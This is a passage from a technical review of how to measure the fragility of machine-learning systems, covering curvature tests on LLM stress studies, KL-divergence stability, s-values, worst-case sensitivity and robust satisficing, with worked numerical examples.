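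When the response model is a straight line, this always increases the gap, because the errors of a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with the designed stress and adjustments based on them can only add variance. A straight-line version of CAFE could therefore never classify a system as fragile. The real method has curved terms and limits stress to the range from 0 to 1. Both can reduce the gap, so the example does not prove that all of the published gap is spurious.

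However, the published results fit this explanation, because architectures with larger model errors tend to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.9. Five architectures are too few to settle the question, and a larger error could also accompany a real difference in behaviour. The 95% intervals do not help settle it, because they come from resampling the same data, and the unexplained variation widens the spread in every resample.

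The paper does not report a simple control, which would be to generate artificial scores from the response model, add random errors of the observed size, and run the same reconstruction. The gap found in the real scores would be evidence about the architectures only if it were larger than the gap in the artificial scores.

De la Chica and colleagues acknowledge that they reconstruct the observed stress instead of measuring it, that individual estimates are not exact, that the study covers only banking, and that the judge may be biased. None of the systems learned from the stress, so the study does not test whether a positive gap leads to improvement. A later change in the gap would also be hard to interpret, because the researchers think it might shrink or stay positive as a system improves.

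The paper also links each architecture's design to the stressor under which its observed spread grows most. For the debate architecture, that stressor is contradictory evidence, under which the standard deviation rises by 0.060. But under the same stressor it rises by 0.057 in the hierarchical architecture and 0.056 in the ensemble, neither of which involves a debate, and the paper gives no intervals for these differences.

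### Stacking instructions

Studies that measure losses at several levels of stress provide direct evidence on accelerating harm. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) gave three language models between one and twenty instructions at once, such as a word limit, a required heading or an output format, and used software to check how many each answer followed. The table shows the share of instructions that the models failed to follow when giving advice. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates and do not appear in the paper.

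| Model | 1 instruction | 5 | 16 | 20 | H around 5 (points) | H around 16 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | 17.3% | 37.9% | 39.6% | −4.6 | −4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.1% | 17.7% | 46.5% | 56.7% | −2.3 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.6% | 15.5% | 74.1% | 80.0% | +6.9 | −11.3 |

The instruction counts are unevenly spaced, so the outer losses need different weights. Five is 4 away from 1 and 11 away from 16, so the loss at 1 gets a weight of 11/15 and the loss at 16 a weight of 4/15. The weighted average is the loss at five instructions on a straight line between the two outer points, and H is this average minus the actual loss at five. The same method gives H at 16, with the losses at 5 and 20 as the outer points.

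GPT-5-mini's failures accelerate after five instructions, then level off because it already breaks most of them. The growth in Sonnet's failures slows throughout, from 3.4 points per additional instruction at first to 0.4 at the end. Gemini's failures rise almost in proportion to the number of instructions. Judging by the published intervals, both of Gemini's H values could be zero, but GPT-5-mini's positive value and Sonnet's negative values are too large to be chance.

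With five instructions, GPT-5-mini had the lowest failure rate of the three models, so this result alone was not enough to predict that it would do far worse than the others with 16. The positive H is not a forecast either, because its calculation includes the loss at 16. A forecast would require calculating H from the results with one, three and five instructions. Anand and Chattaraj tested all three levels but show the failure rate with three instructions only as a point on a graph.

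They also report that an S-shaped curve best fits the results for Sonnet and GPT-5-mini. That fit does not show whether failures accelerate at a given number of instructions, because H around 5 instructions is positive for one model and negative for the other.

Some of the failures come from the test itself, because 15 of the 231 possible pairs of instructions are contradictory, such as a limit of 50 words and a minimum of 150. A random set of five instructions contains 0.6 such pairs on average, and a set of 16 contains about eight, so even a perfect model would have to break some instructions in the larger sets. The results also depend on the task. In coding, failures grew roughly linearly, and GPT-5-mini nearly matched Sonnet.

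Stricter scoring can hide differences altogether. In the preprint *Prompt Design at Scale*, which has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) counted a response as successful only if it followed every rule. With 80 or more rules, none of the five models produced a successful response. The loss is therefore 100% at 80, 120 and 160 rules, and H around 120 is zero even though the models always fail at these rule counts.

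### Longer inputs

Eliav's second experiment placed facts about fictional solar systems, guilds and creatures in documents of up to 512,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The models recalled the facts almost perfectly up to about 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, then their recall fell sharply.

This is stronger evidence of acceleration than most results, because it hardly depends on the units. No change of units can straighten a curve that stays flat and then rises. If the losses at three lengths are 0%, 0% and 40%, H is positive whether the tester counts tokens, pages or doublings of length.

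As the models neared their limits, their refusal rates rose from 0% to between 79% and 90%. They never invented a fact when asked 5,760 questions about things the document did not contain. A clinic or a court would probably prefer a refusal to an invented answer, so a loss that counts refusals and wrong answers equally would overstate the harm from long documents.

*Instruction Capacity* (2026) gives a formula for a related failure, in which models working through a text to replace certain words according to rules sometimes lost the text altogether. The odds of this were roughly proportional to the text's length raised to the power 3.5. The number of rules did not affect the odds when the length and the share of words to be replaced were held fixed.

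If a model loses the text 1% of the time at some starting length, the formula gives the following failure rates, with H again calculated from them.

| Length, as a multiple of the starting length | Failure rate | H with a step of one starting length (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | – |
| 2 | 10.3% | +6.3 |
| 3 | 32.1% | +1.2 |
| 4 | 56.4% | −3.4 |
| 5 | 73.8% | – |

Under this formula, failures accelerate until the model loses about 36% of texts, then flatten.

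### Noisy words and characters

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, studied nine models that convert sentences into lists of numbers, which search engines use to compare meanings. They deleted random words or replaced random characters and measured how well the models' similarity ratings still matched human ones. At noise level ε, the models kept approximately e^(−kε) of their original quality, where a higher k means faster decay. The table gives the losses implied by the fitted values of k, with H calculated for noise levels of 0%, 10% and 20%.

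| Type of noise | Decay rate k | Loss at 10% | Loss at 20% | H (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted words, typical model | 1.5 | 13.9% | 25.9% | −1.0 |
| Replaced characters, least affected model | 5.68 | 43.3% | 67.9% | −9.4 |
| Replaced characters, most affected model | 8.70 | 58.1% | 82.4% | −16.9 |

The first character replacements cause most of the loss in quality. The model that loses the most quality also has the most negative H, so ranking the models by H alone would rate it the sturdiest.

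The negative sign follows from the choice of curve, since an exponential decay always flattens. For deleted words, the measured values suggest that the loss is instead proportional to the noise. The models kept 87% to 89% of their quality at 10% noise and 63% to 65% at 30%. Using the middle of each range, they lost 12 points over the first 10% of noise and 24 over the next 20%. Tao and colleagues also note that deleted words depart mildly from a simple exponential. For replaced characters, the measured losses at 10% noise were 37% to 49%, lower than the fitted ones, so the true flattening is probably weaker than in the table. A tester should therefore calculate H from measured losses where possible, not from a fitted curve.

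Part of the difference between the two types of noise comes from how models divide text into tokens. Replacing one character can break a token into several unrelated ones, while deleting a word leaves the other words intact. At the same noise level, replacing characters changed the sequence of tokens 4 to 10 times as much as deleting words did.

### When the levels are not doses

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four models on 4,473 altered versions of school maths problems, using seven types of stress at five levels each. The combined accuracy of the strongest model, o4-mini, fell from 98% on the original problems to 65% at level 5. The decline was gentle up to level 4, so failure appears to accelerate as stress increases.

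However, Golsefid attributes the sudden drop mainly to one of the seven types, in which the model should recognise that a question has no answer. Each level of this type uses a different kind of question. Level 1 problems lack essential information, which the models recognised 92% to 95% of the time. Level 5 problems rest on an impossible premise, which three of the four models recognised only 7% to 8% of the time. Moving from level 4 to level 5 therefore changes the kind of question, and an H calculated across these levels would depend on the order in which the tester listed them.

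Conflicting instructions are a partial exception because their levels get more forceful, from a mild suggestion to a fake administrator's command. Accuracy fell below 80% of its original value for all four models, at level 2 for gpt-4o-mini, level 4 for phi4-mini and level 5 for the other two. The steps between levels may not be equal, so the results show roughly where each model fails but not how sharply its losses accelerate.

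### Whether curvature predicts later failure

None of these studies tests whether a model with a high H before release fails more often in later use. Tao and colleagues come closest. They averaged the response curves of all but one of their language models and used the average to predict how much character noise would change the remaining model's output, with an average error of 3.5%. This shows that one model's response can help predict another's, but only for the same artificial noise that produced the curves.

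## The smallest shift that causes failure

Unlike the three-point test, stability does not require the tester to pick a stressor. The analyst chooses an unacceptable level of average loss and calculates the smallest change in the mix of cases that would raise the loss to that level.

Let P be the reference distribution, R the loss and y the unacceptable level. Namkoong and colleagues define stability as

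I_y = the smallest KL(Q‖P) among all distributions Q whose average loss is at least y.

KL(Q‖P), the KL divergence of a new distribution Q from P, is the average over Q of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each case is under Q than under P. It is measured in nats, and is zero if Q and P are the same and infinite if Q includes cases that P rules out. A higher stability is better because it takes a larger shift to cause failure.

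Namkoong et al. credit Lemaître et al. and Bachoc et al. with proposing the measure. The main contribution of Namkoong et al. is to work out how accurately anyone can estimate it.

KL divergence does not depend on the units of the inputs, so stability avoids one of the problems with H. A shift towards noisier images has the same size whether the tester records the amplitude of the noise or its power. The units of the loss still matter because y is an average loss.

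### Choosing a loss instead of a shift

Many methods for robust decisions instead have the analyst first state how large a shift is plausible, then calculate the worst average loss within that limit. A clinic can usually decide whether it could tolerate a 20% error rate, but hardly anyone can judge whether a shift of 0.1 nats is plausible.

Namkoong and colleagues compare this with the debate over smoking and lung cancer. Critics suggested that an unmeasured factor, such as a hormone, might explain the link. Researchers worked out how strong such a factor would have to be to explain the data, without having to estimate its actual strength, and found that it would have to be unrealistically strong.

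People could dismiss the hidden hormone in the analogy because they had some idea of how strong hormonal effects are. A stability of 0.04 nats is hard to interpret without a similar idea of how much conditions usually change. An evaluator can rank two systems on the same data without this knowledge, but needs it to decide whether either one is safe to deploy.

### The dual formula and the exponential tilt

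The definition involves a search over every possible distribution, but the search reduces to a single number, λ. For any λ of zero or more, multiply the probability of each case by e^(λR) and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. This is an exponential tilt. It makes cases with high losses more common, and does so more strongly as λ rises. Call the tilted distribution P_λ. For any other distribution Q,

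KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖P_λ) + λ × E_Q[R] − log E_P[e^(λR)].

The first term on the right is never negative, and E_Q[R] is at least y for any shift that causes failure. Every such shift must therefore have a size of at least λy − log E_P[e^(λR)], whichever λ we choose. If we choose the λ at which the tilted distribution has an average loss of exactly y, then P_λ is itself a shift that causes failure, and its size equals this lower bound. No smaller shift can do the same, so

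I_y = max over λ ≥ 0 of { λy − log E_P[e^(λR)] }.

This is the dual formula. It applies when y lies between the current average loss and the highest possible loss.

To estimate stability from data, the analyst replaces E_P with the average over the observed losses. The delivery robot's ten trips were late by 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 4, 9 and 14 minutes, counting early arrivals as zero. The average is 3 minutes. Suppose an average of 6 would be unacceptable. The tilted average is 5.8 minutes at λ = 0.10 and 6.1 at λ = 0.11. Because it always rises with λ, a computer can find where it reaches 6 by repeatedly halving the interval between those two values. This happens at about λ = 0.107, where the formula gives a stability of 0.17 nats.

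The tilt also identifies the damaging shift, in which the share of trips that are 14 minutes late rises from 10% to 28% and the share that arrive on time falls from 50% to 31%. An engineer can look for what the worst trips have in common, such as rain or a particular route, and ask whether such trips could become that frequent.

### An exponential loss and classifier B

Suppose losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and y is 2. Then E[e^(λR)] is 1/(1 − λ), the best λ is 1 − 1/y, and

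I_y = y − 1 − log y = 2 − 1 − 0.693 = 0.307 nats.

The damaging shift turns the losses into an exponential distribution with mean 2. Gaussian losses with the same mean and standard deviation as the original losses have a stability of (y − 1)²/2, or 0.5 nats. The exponential system is less stable because its tail already contains more of the high losses that the tilt makes more common.

Classifier B reaches a 20% error rate when its bad group grows from 10% to 20% of the inputs. The size of this shift is

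0.2 × log(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.9) = 0.139 − 0.094 = 0.044 nats.

Classifier A has a conditional risk of 10% everywhere, so reweighting the inputs cannot change its average risk, and its stability is infinite at any risk level above 10%. A is therefore perfectly stable by this measure but fragile by the three-point test, which adds noise that the reference data do not contain.

Large deviations theory, the study of very unlikely averages, offers one way to interpret the 0.044 nats. Even without a shift, a batch of m random cases can have an average loss of y or more by chance, with probability at most e^(−m × I_y). For B and a batch of 100 images, this bound is 1.2%, and the exact probability is about 0.2%. These figures help show how large 0.044 nats is, but they do not give the probability of a real shift, because real shifts do not come from random sampling.

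### Why conditional risk comes first

These results for A and B use conditional risk. If the analyst used the loss on each image instead, both would have a stability of 0.044 nats, because stability depends only on the distribution of R and their recorded losses have the same distribution. Every classifier with the same error rate would have the same stability, so the measure would provide no information beyond accuracy.

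For A, that 0.044 nats would describe a shift towards the images it happened to get wrong, which no change in the mix of inputs could produce. The analyst therefore has to choose the variables Z whose distribution might change, such as a patient's age and health, and estimate the expected loss for each value of Z. Stability is the smallest change in the distribution of Z that raises the average of these expected losses to y. This assumes that the relation between Z and everything else, including the model's errors, stays the same.

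Namkoong and colleagues split their data into four parts. They train the classifier on the first part and adjust its predicted probabilities on the second. They train an auxiliary model on the third to predict the classifier's loss from Z, then calculate stability from that model's predictions on the fourth.

Errors in the auxiliary model can make the estimated stability too high or too low. Suppose Z only roughly identifies B's bad group, and the analyst sees a 50% risk in a fifth of the images and none elsewhere. That group's share of the images would have to double for the error rate to reach 20%, so the estimated stability would be 0.105 nats, more than twice the true value. Overfitting has the opposite effect. If the auxiliary model predicts a 5% risk for half of A's images and 15% for the other half, a shift of 0.08 nats appears to raise A's error to 12%, although no reweighting can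 do so.

### When the data run out

Stability against a large deterioration depends on rare, high losses, so it becomes harder to estimate as y rises. For exponential losses with mean 1, the estimator averages e^(λR) at λ = 1 − 1/y. The variance of this quantity is finite only if 2λ is below 1, that is, if y is below 2. The error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n observations, but when y is above 2 it shrinks more slowly, in proportion to n^(−1/y).

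The table shows the consequences, ignoring logarithmic factors. The third column gives the share of reference losses, starting from the highest, that together receive half the total weight after the tilt.

| Unacceptable level y | True stability (nats) | Share of losses that carries half the weight | Increase in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.09 | 35% | 4 times |
| 2 | 0.31 | 25% | 4 times |
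| 4 | 1.61 | 6% | 16 times |
| 6 | 3.21 | 1.6% | 64 times |
| 10 | 6.70 | 0.1% | 1,024 times |

With 1,000 observations and y = 10, half the weight should rest on the single largest loss. But in 96% of such samples, every loss is below 10, so no reweighting can produce an average of 10. The estimate is then infinite, and the system appears perfectly stable only because the sample contains no sufficiently bad case.

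Namkoong and colleagues prove that a better estimator would not solve this. They study a class of distributions in which the probability of a loss above t falls roughly as e^(−σt). The best achievable error across this class shrinks as

n^(−min{1/2, α/(σy)}),

where α, a number below 1, describes the class more precisely. (The exponential example corresponds to σ = 1 and α close to 1.) The change from one rate to the other is what they call a phase transition. A larger σ makes estimation harder, even though it means a lighter tail, because losses near y are then rarer. If the analyst does not know σ, the error can shrink as slowly as 1/log n, in which case going from a thousand observations to a million only halves it.

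The phase transition does not occur for losses that have very light tails, such as Gaussian ones, or an upper limit. The conditional risk of a classifier cannot exceed 100%, so its stability can always be estimated at the usual rate. Small groups are still a problem in practice, because a sample of 1,000 images has a 37% chance of missing a group that makes up 0.1% of the data. The estimate then cannot reflect the model's failures in that group.

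### Three scheduling policies

Namkoong and colleagues first tested the measure on a simulated queue with one server and three types of job. The cost of a job was the square of the time it spent in the system, multiplied by 1, 3 or 6 depending on its type. They compared three ways of deciding which job to serve next:

- First in, first out serves jobs in order of arrival.
- The generalised cμ rule serves the job for which waiting costs are rising fastest, after allowing for how quickly the server can finish it.
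- A deep Q-network, a neural network trained by trial and error, learned its policy in the simulator.

They ran each policy 100,000 times and set y at 3,721, about twice the network's average cost.

| Policy | Average cost | Stability (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 1,862 | 0.157 |
| Generalised cμ rule | 1,929 | 0.212 |
| First in, first out | 2,346 | 0.039 |

The network had the lowest average cost, but the cμ rule was more stable. Namkoong and colleagues then simulated five shifts, including a sudden rise in arrivals, a gradual slowdown of the server and cyclical demand. They report that the cμ rule was considerably more robust than the network, even though it kept using the old service rates. They warn that stability may be a poor guide to the differences between systems when the real shift does not resemble the worst-case one.

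The 2022 version of the paper gives the same ranking at the same threshold but different values: 0.225 for the network, 0.236 for the cμ rule and 0.108 for first in, first out. This last policy involves no training, and its average cost differs by only 0.4% between the versions, yet its stability fell by 64%. The simulations may have differed in other ways, but a change this large in a measure that depends on the tail is a good reason to report an error bar with every estimate.

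Namkoong and colleagues also argue that stability separates the policies better than the worst average cost under shifts up to a fixed size, because the ranking by worst cost changes with the size chosen. But the two measures are inverses of each other, so this advantage is smaller than it looks. If a shift of 0.157 nats is the smallest that raises the network's average cost to 3,721, then 3,721 is also the worst average cost that a shift of 0.157 nats can cause. Any reversal in one ranking must therefore appear in the other. At a threshold of 1,900, for example, the cμ rule fails without any shift, while the network does not. The paper plots stability only for thresholds from 3,000 to 4,000, where the ranking stays the same.

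### Three healthcare models

The second experiment returns to the hypothetical analyst of 2015 and adds a third model, logistic regression. The models use 396 variables from a US health survey to predict whether a low-income person has visited a doctor's office in the past two weeks. The stabilities in the table come from the paper's 2022 version, in which Namkoong and colleagues let the distribution of a few core variables, including education, working hours and home visits by health professionals, change. The error rate treated as unacceptable is 44%, about three times that of LightGBM, the gradient-boosted tree model.

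| Model | Error rate, 2015 | Stability (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 14.87% | 0.638 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.965 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.709 |

LightGBM had the lowest error rate and the lowest stability. Its accuracy fell substantially on data from 2016 to 2018, while the accuracy of the other two held up. Namkoong and colleagues found that LightGBM relied too heavily on the number of home visits, whose distribution changed a great deal after 2015.

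This is encouraging, because the analyst could have calculated all three stabilities in 2015. But the sizes of the gaps are misleading. Logistic regression scored 0.256 nats higher on stability than the random forest, yet the two performed similarly in later years. The random forest scored only 0.071 nats higher than LightGBM, which proved the least reliable of the three. With just three models, a random guess would also have picked the least reliable one a third of the time.

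The result also depends on the choice of core variables. In the revised version, Namkoong and colleagues start with a longer list, which includes medical spending and months without insurance, and LightGBM is again the least stable model. They describe the misleading comparison between logistic regression and the random forest as a limitation of the original list, and say that a principled way to choose the variables has yet to be found. Both lists include home visits, whose distribution later changed greatly. An analyst who had left out that variable might have missed LightGBM's weakness.

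### The s-value

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, apply the same idea to statistical findings. A p-value measures whether a finding could be an accident of sampling from a fixed population, while the s-value measures whether a change in the population could reverse it. They find the smallest shift, in KL divergence, that brings an estimate such as an average or a regression slope to zero, and define

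s = e^(−size of that shift).

An s-value near 1 means that a tiny shift is enough, and an s-value of 0 means that no reweighting of the data is enough. The s-value of the average of R − y equals e^(−I_y), so it gives the same information as stability, but on a scale from 0 to 1. B's s-value for a 20% error rate is 0.96, and the exponential example's is 0.74.

Their example is Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets with almost the same regression line. Each has a slope of 0.5 and a p-value of 0.002, but the s-values are 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0. The second data set lies on a curve that rises and then falls, so giving more weight to the points on the right is enough to flatten the line.

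The fourth data set shows a weakness of the measure. Ten of its eleven points have the same horizontal position, so the slope depends entirely on the remaining point. Most statisticians would not trust this slope, but it gets the best possible s-value. The lone point is higher than all the others, so the line slopes upward however much weight each point receives. New data at other horizontal positions could easily flatten the line, but the s-value only accounts for reweighting the existing points.

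Gupta and Rothenhäusler also define s-values for single variables, which allow only that variable's distribution to change. For the first data set, the s-value drops from 0.465 to 0 if only the horizontal positions may shift. Comparing these s-values shows which variables a finding is sensitive to. Researchers can then collect summary statistics on those variables in the new population and use them to correct the estimate.

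Based on their experience, they recommend treating an s-value above 0.6 as a warning, though they say the warning level should depend on how much change one expects. An s-value of 0.6 corresponds to 0.51 nats, the size of the shift if B's bad group grows from 10% to 50% of the inputs. By this standard, all three scheduling policies are unstable at their threshold and all three healthcare models, including LightGBM, are stable at theirs. A fixed warning level works poorly because stability depends on how much deterioration the analyst has chosen to tolerate.

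### Shifts that bring in new inputs

Optimal transport extends stability to inputs that are absent from the reference data. It measures the difference between two distributions by the least total cost of moving probability from one to the other, so a slightly noisier image is a small change and not an infinite one. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, combine this with reweighting. A shift can alter an input, change its weight, or do both, and the cost for each data point is

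θ₁ × (new weight) × (squared distance moved) + θ₂ × (cost of changing the weight).

θ₁ sets the penalty for changing inputs, and θ₂ sets the penalty for reweighting data points. Stability is the smallest average penalty among changes that raise the average loss to the unacceptable level. If θ₁ is infinite, inputs cannot change, and the measure reduces to the versions based on reweighting alone. If θ₂ is infinite, the weights are fixed and only the inputs can change. The method never changes a data point's label, because it treats the labels as fully reliable.

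This version also has a dual formula. With a cost of reweighting based on KL divergence, it is

max over h ≥ 0 of { h × r − θ₂ × log E_P[e^(ℓ_h/θ₂)] },

where r is the unacceptable level and h plays the role of λ. The loss in the original formula gives way to ℓ_h, the highest value of h × loss − θ₁ × (squared distance) that any nearby input can reach. For a classifier with losses of 0 or 1, this equals h − θ₁d, or zero if that is negative, where d is the squared distance from an image to the nearest misclassified input. In the most damaging shift, each image either moves just far enough to cause an error or stays where it is. Images that are close to an error also gain weight.

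Suppose the weights are fixed, and the error rates of A and B must both rise from 10% to 20%. The smallest shift that does this moves the tenth of the images that are correctly classified but closest to an error. If each of these is 0.1 units from an error for A and 0.2 for B, the average squared distance moved over all images is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 for A and 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004 for B. A is then more fragile than B, as in the test with added noise, whereas stability based on reweighting gave the opposite ranking.

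The extra flexibility requires the analyst to choose how to measure distance between inputs and how heavily to penalize moving them relative to reweighting them. Each choice can affect the ranking. Squared distance between pixels, for example, is a poor guide to how likely a camera is to produce the altered image. The calculation is also difficult for neural networks because the worst nearby input is hard to find. If the search misses it, ℓ_h comes out too low and the system looks more stable than it is.

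Blanchet and colleagues applied the measure to models that predict income, health insurance and deaths from COVID-19. They used it to compare models and to find the features each model is most sensitive to, which can guide attempts to improve the model.

### Related work from 2025 and 2026

With a similar aim, *Inference Headroom Ratio* (2026) proposes a measure of how much more shift a system can absorb before its inferences break down. It is meant for use before any loss of performance is visible. Ordinary drift detectors raise an alarm only after the inputs or outputs have changed.

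*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) addresses the stage after a shift, when data from the new conditions are available. Its method, SHIFT, tests whether performance has dropped substantially in any sufficiently large group. The user sets the smallest drop that matters. Like y, this threshold is a judgement about performance, not about the size of a shift. The user also sets a minimum group size, because the test is less able to detect a decline in smaller groups.

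*What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) describes a failure that stability cannot detect. Two models estimated temperature from different sets of sensors. They were similarly accurate, responded similarly to noise, and remained accurate on later data, but their readings diverged systematically as conditions changed. Suppose one model reads a degree too high on hot days and the other a degree too low. Their squared errors are identical, so their stabilities are too, but an engineer who replaces one model with the other on a hot day will see the readings jump by two degrees.

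## How fast the worst case grows with the shift

Stability has an inverse, the worst average loss that a shift of a given size can cause. With P for the reference distribution and D for the distance between two distributions,

V(ε) = the highest average loss among all distributions Q with D(Q, P) ≤ ε.

V(0) is the average loss on the reference data. The table shows V for classifiers A and B, calculated from their conditional risks with KL divergence as the distance. The last column gives an approximation derived below.

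| Permitted shift (nats) | A | B, exact | B, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 14.5% | 14.2% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 25.7% | 23.4% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 49.5% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 68.9% | 52.4% |

On a graph of V against ε, A is a flat line. B rises steeply at first, then flattens and reaches 100% at 2.3 nats, where every input comes from the bad group. Two measures of fragility are slopes on this graph. Worst-case sensitivity is the slope of the curve at ε = 0. The fragility measure of robust satisficing is the slope of a straight line that starts at a target loss and never falls below the curve.

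### The slope at zero

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2020), in *Worst-Case Sensitivity*, define their measure as

S = the limit of [V(ε) − V(0)] / g(ε) as ε shrinks to zero.

For many distances, V starts as a straight line, so g(ε) is ε and S is an ordinary slope. With KL divergence, V initially rises in proportion to √ε, so its ordinary slope at ε = 0 is infinite, and g(ε) is √ε instead.

The measure turns out to be a measure of how spread out the losses are. To see why, let w be the factor by which a shift multiplies the probability of each case. The average of w over the reference data is 1, so the shift changes the average loss by

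E[(w − 1) × (R − mean of R)],

which is the covariance of w and the loss R. If every case has the same loss, this is zero and no reweighting can do any harm. For small shifts, the KL divergence is about half the variance of w, so a shift of size ε allows w a standard deviation of about √(2ε). A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which gives

V(ε) ≈ mean of R + √(2ε) × standard deviation of R.

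The worst shift reaches this limit by raising each case's probability in proportion to how far its loss is above the mean. This reweighting is the exponential tilt for small λ.

B's conditional risk is 1 for a tenth of the inputs and 0 for the rest, so its standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.3. At ε = 0.01, the formula gives 10% + 0.141 × 30%, or 14.2%. The exact figure is slightly higher, at 14.5%, because a few of B's risks are very high. A's conditional risk has no spread, so its worst error rate stays at 10%. As with stability, using the raw zeros and ones instead of the conditional risks would hide this difference between A and B.

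Gotoh and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, worst-case sensitivity has three properties of a measure of spread. It is zero only if all losses are equal, it doubles if all losses double, and it does not change if every loss rises by the same amount. A classifier that is wrong on every image therefore has a sensitivity of zero, so sensitivity is useful only alongside the average loss.

### How the distance determines the kind of spread

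Standard deviation is the relevant measure of spread for KL divergence and similar smooth distances, but other distances lead to other measures. Suppose one delivery robot is 2 minutes late on nine trips out of ten and 12 minutes late on the tenth. A second robot is on time for half its trips and 6 minutes late for the other half. Both have an average lateness of 3 minutes and a standard deviation of 3 minutes.

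| Limit on the shift | Worst-case sensitivity | One long delay | Five short delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | √2 × standard deviation | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Total of all absolute changes in probability | half the gap between the highest and lowest loss | 5 | 3 |
| No case becomes more than 1 + ε times as likely | mean loss minus lowest loss | 1 | 3 |
| A share ε of cases moves to the highest loss | highest loss minus mean loss | 9 | 3 |

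The two robots are equally sensitive when the shift is measured by KL divergence. The robot with one long delay is a third as sensitive as the other if the analyst caps how much more likely any case can become, but three times as sensitive if cases can move to the highest loss. Under the cap, a small shift takes probability from the best outcomes and spreads it over all the others, so the measured sensitivity depends on how good the best outcomes are. Gotoh and colleagues warn that a decision chosen with such a cap may have a longer tail of bad outcomes. A decision that is robust by one distance can be more fragile by another than the decision with the lowest average loss.

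Under optimal transport, which lets inputs change, sensitivity is instead the steepest rise in loss per unit of distance that any input moves. In the earlier example, the images closest to an error were 0.1 units away for A and 0.2 for B. If 1% of the images move just far enough to cause errors, the average distance moved across all images is 0.001 units for A and 0.002 for B. The sensitivities are therefore 10 for A and 5 for B, whereas A's sensitivity to reweighting is zero.

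### What happens beyond small shifts

The slope at zero contains little information about rare groups. Consider a classifier C that also has a 10% error rate. It misclassifies every image in a group that makes up 0.1% of the data, and it misclassifies 9.9% of the other images. The standard deviation of its conditional risk is 2.8 percentage points, about a tenth of B's. For a shift of 1 nat, the formula gives a worst error rate of 14.0%, but the exact rate is 29.8%, because the shift can increase the group's share of the inputs from 0.1% to 22%.

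Gotoh and colleagues show that, for all the distances they consider, V never gets steeper as ε grows. So for distances where V starts as a straight line, its slope at zero is an upper limit on the damage per unit of shift. KL divergence has no such limit, because the slope of V with respect to ε is infinite at zero. The approximation based on √ε can be too low, as it is for B at every nonzero shift size in the table.

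### A rate that covers every shift

Robust satisficing, which Long, Sim and Zhou introduced in 2023, avoids the restriction to small shifts. The analyst sets a target τ for the average loss and finds

κ = the smallest rate for which E_Q[R] ≤ τ + κ × D(Q, P) for every distribution Q.

On the graph, κ is the slope of the shallowest line that starts at height τ on the vertical axis and never falls below the curve. A lower κ means that losses beyond the target grow more slowly with the shift. κ is infinite if the system already misses its target on the reference data, and zero if no shift can push the average loss above the target.

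For KL divergence, we can find κ from the identity used for stability. Setting λ = 1/κ and rearranging gives

E_Q[R] − κ × KL(Q‖P) = κ × log E_P[e^(R/κ)] − κ × KL(Q‖P_λ),

where P_λ is the tilted distribution. The last term is zero when Q = P_λ and otherwise lowers the total. The left side is therefore at most κ × log E_P[e^(R/κ)], and the condition holds for every Q as long as this is no higher than τ. The smallest such κ solves

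κ × log E_P[e^(R/κ)] = τ.

For B with a target of 20%, the equation is κ × log(0.9 + 0.1e^(1/κ)) = 0.2, which gives κ = 0.66 per nat. B's error rate can never exceed 20% by more than 0.66 percentage points for each hundredth of a nat of shift. This limit equals B's worst error rate at 0.20 nats, where the bad group makes up 33% of the inputs, and is looser elsewhere. At 0.01 nats, it allows 20.7%, but B's worst error rate is 14.5%. A's κ is zero for any target of 10% or more.

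Unlike the slope at zero, κ distinguishes the two robots under KL divergence. With a target of 5 minutes, it is 4.0 minutes per nat for the robot with one long delay and 1.5 for the other. But κ depends heavily on the target. B's κ is 1.14 with a target of 15%, 0.66 with 20% and 0.23 with 50%, so an analyst can make any system look less fragile by accepting higher losses. When the target is only slightly above the current average, κ is roughly the variance of the losses divided by twice the gap, so it contains much the same information as the slope at zero.

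### The fragility index for classifiers

In *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning*, Cui, Long and colleagues (2025) use κ to measure how confidently a classifier makes mistakes. They pair each patient who has a disease with one who doesn't, and define the ranking error as the predicted probability of disease for the healthy patient minus that for the ill one. A positive error means the classifier ranks the pair the wrong way round. The fragility index is κ for this error, usually with a target of zero.

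In their example, two classifiers give the two ill patients probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. The first gives the two healthy patients 0.2 and 0.7, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.8. The classifiers have the same accuracy, and each misranks one of the four pairs of an ill and a healthy patient, so they also have the same AUC (the probability of ranking a random pair correctly). But the index is 0.073 for the first, which misranks its pair by 0.1, and 0.163 for the second, which misranks its pair by 0.2.

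The index also puts an upper bound on how common large errors can be. With a target of zero, the share of pairs with a ranking error of θ or more is at most e^(−θ/index). For the second classifier and θ = 0.2, this bound is 29%, and the actual share is 25%.

However, a classifier can get a lower index just by becoming less confident. If the second classifier moved all its probabilities nine tenths of the way towards 0.5, every ranking error would shrink to a tenth of its size, and the index would drop from 0.163 to 0.016. Its rankings and its decisions at a cut-off of 0.5 would not change. A classifier that gave every patient a probability of 0.5 would have an index of zero. The index is therefore of little use for comparing two classifiers unless their probabilities are about equally well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the disease occurs.

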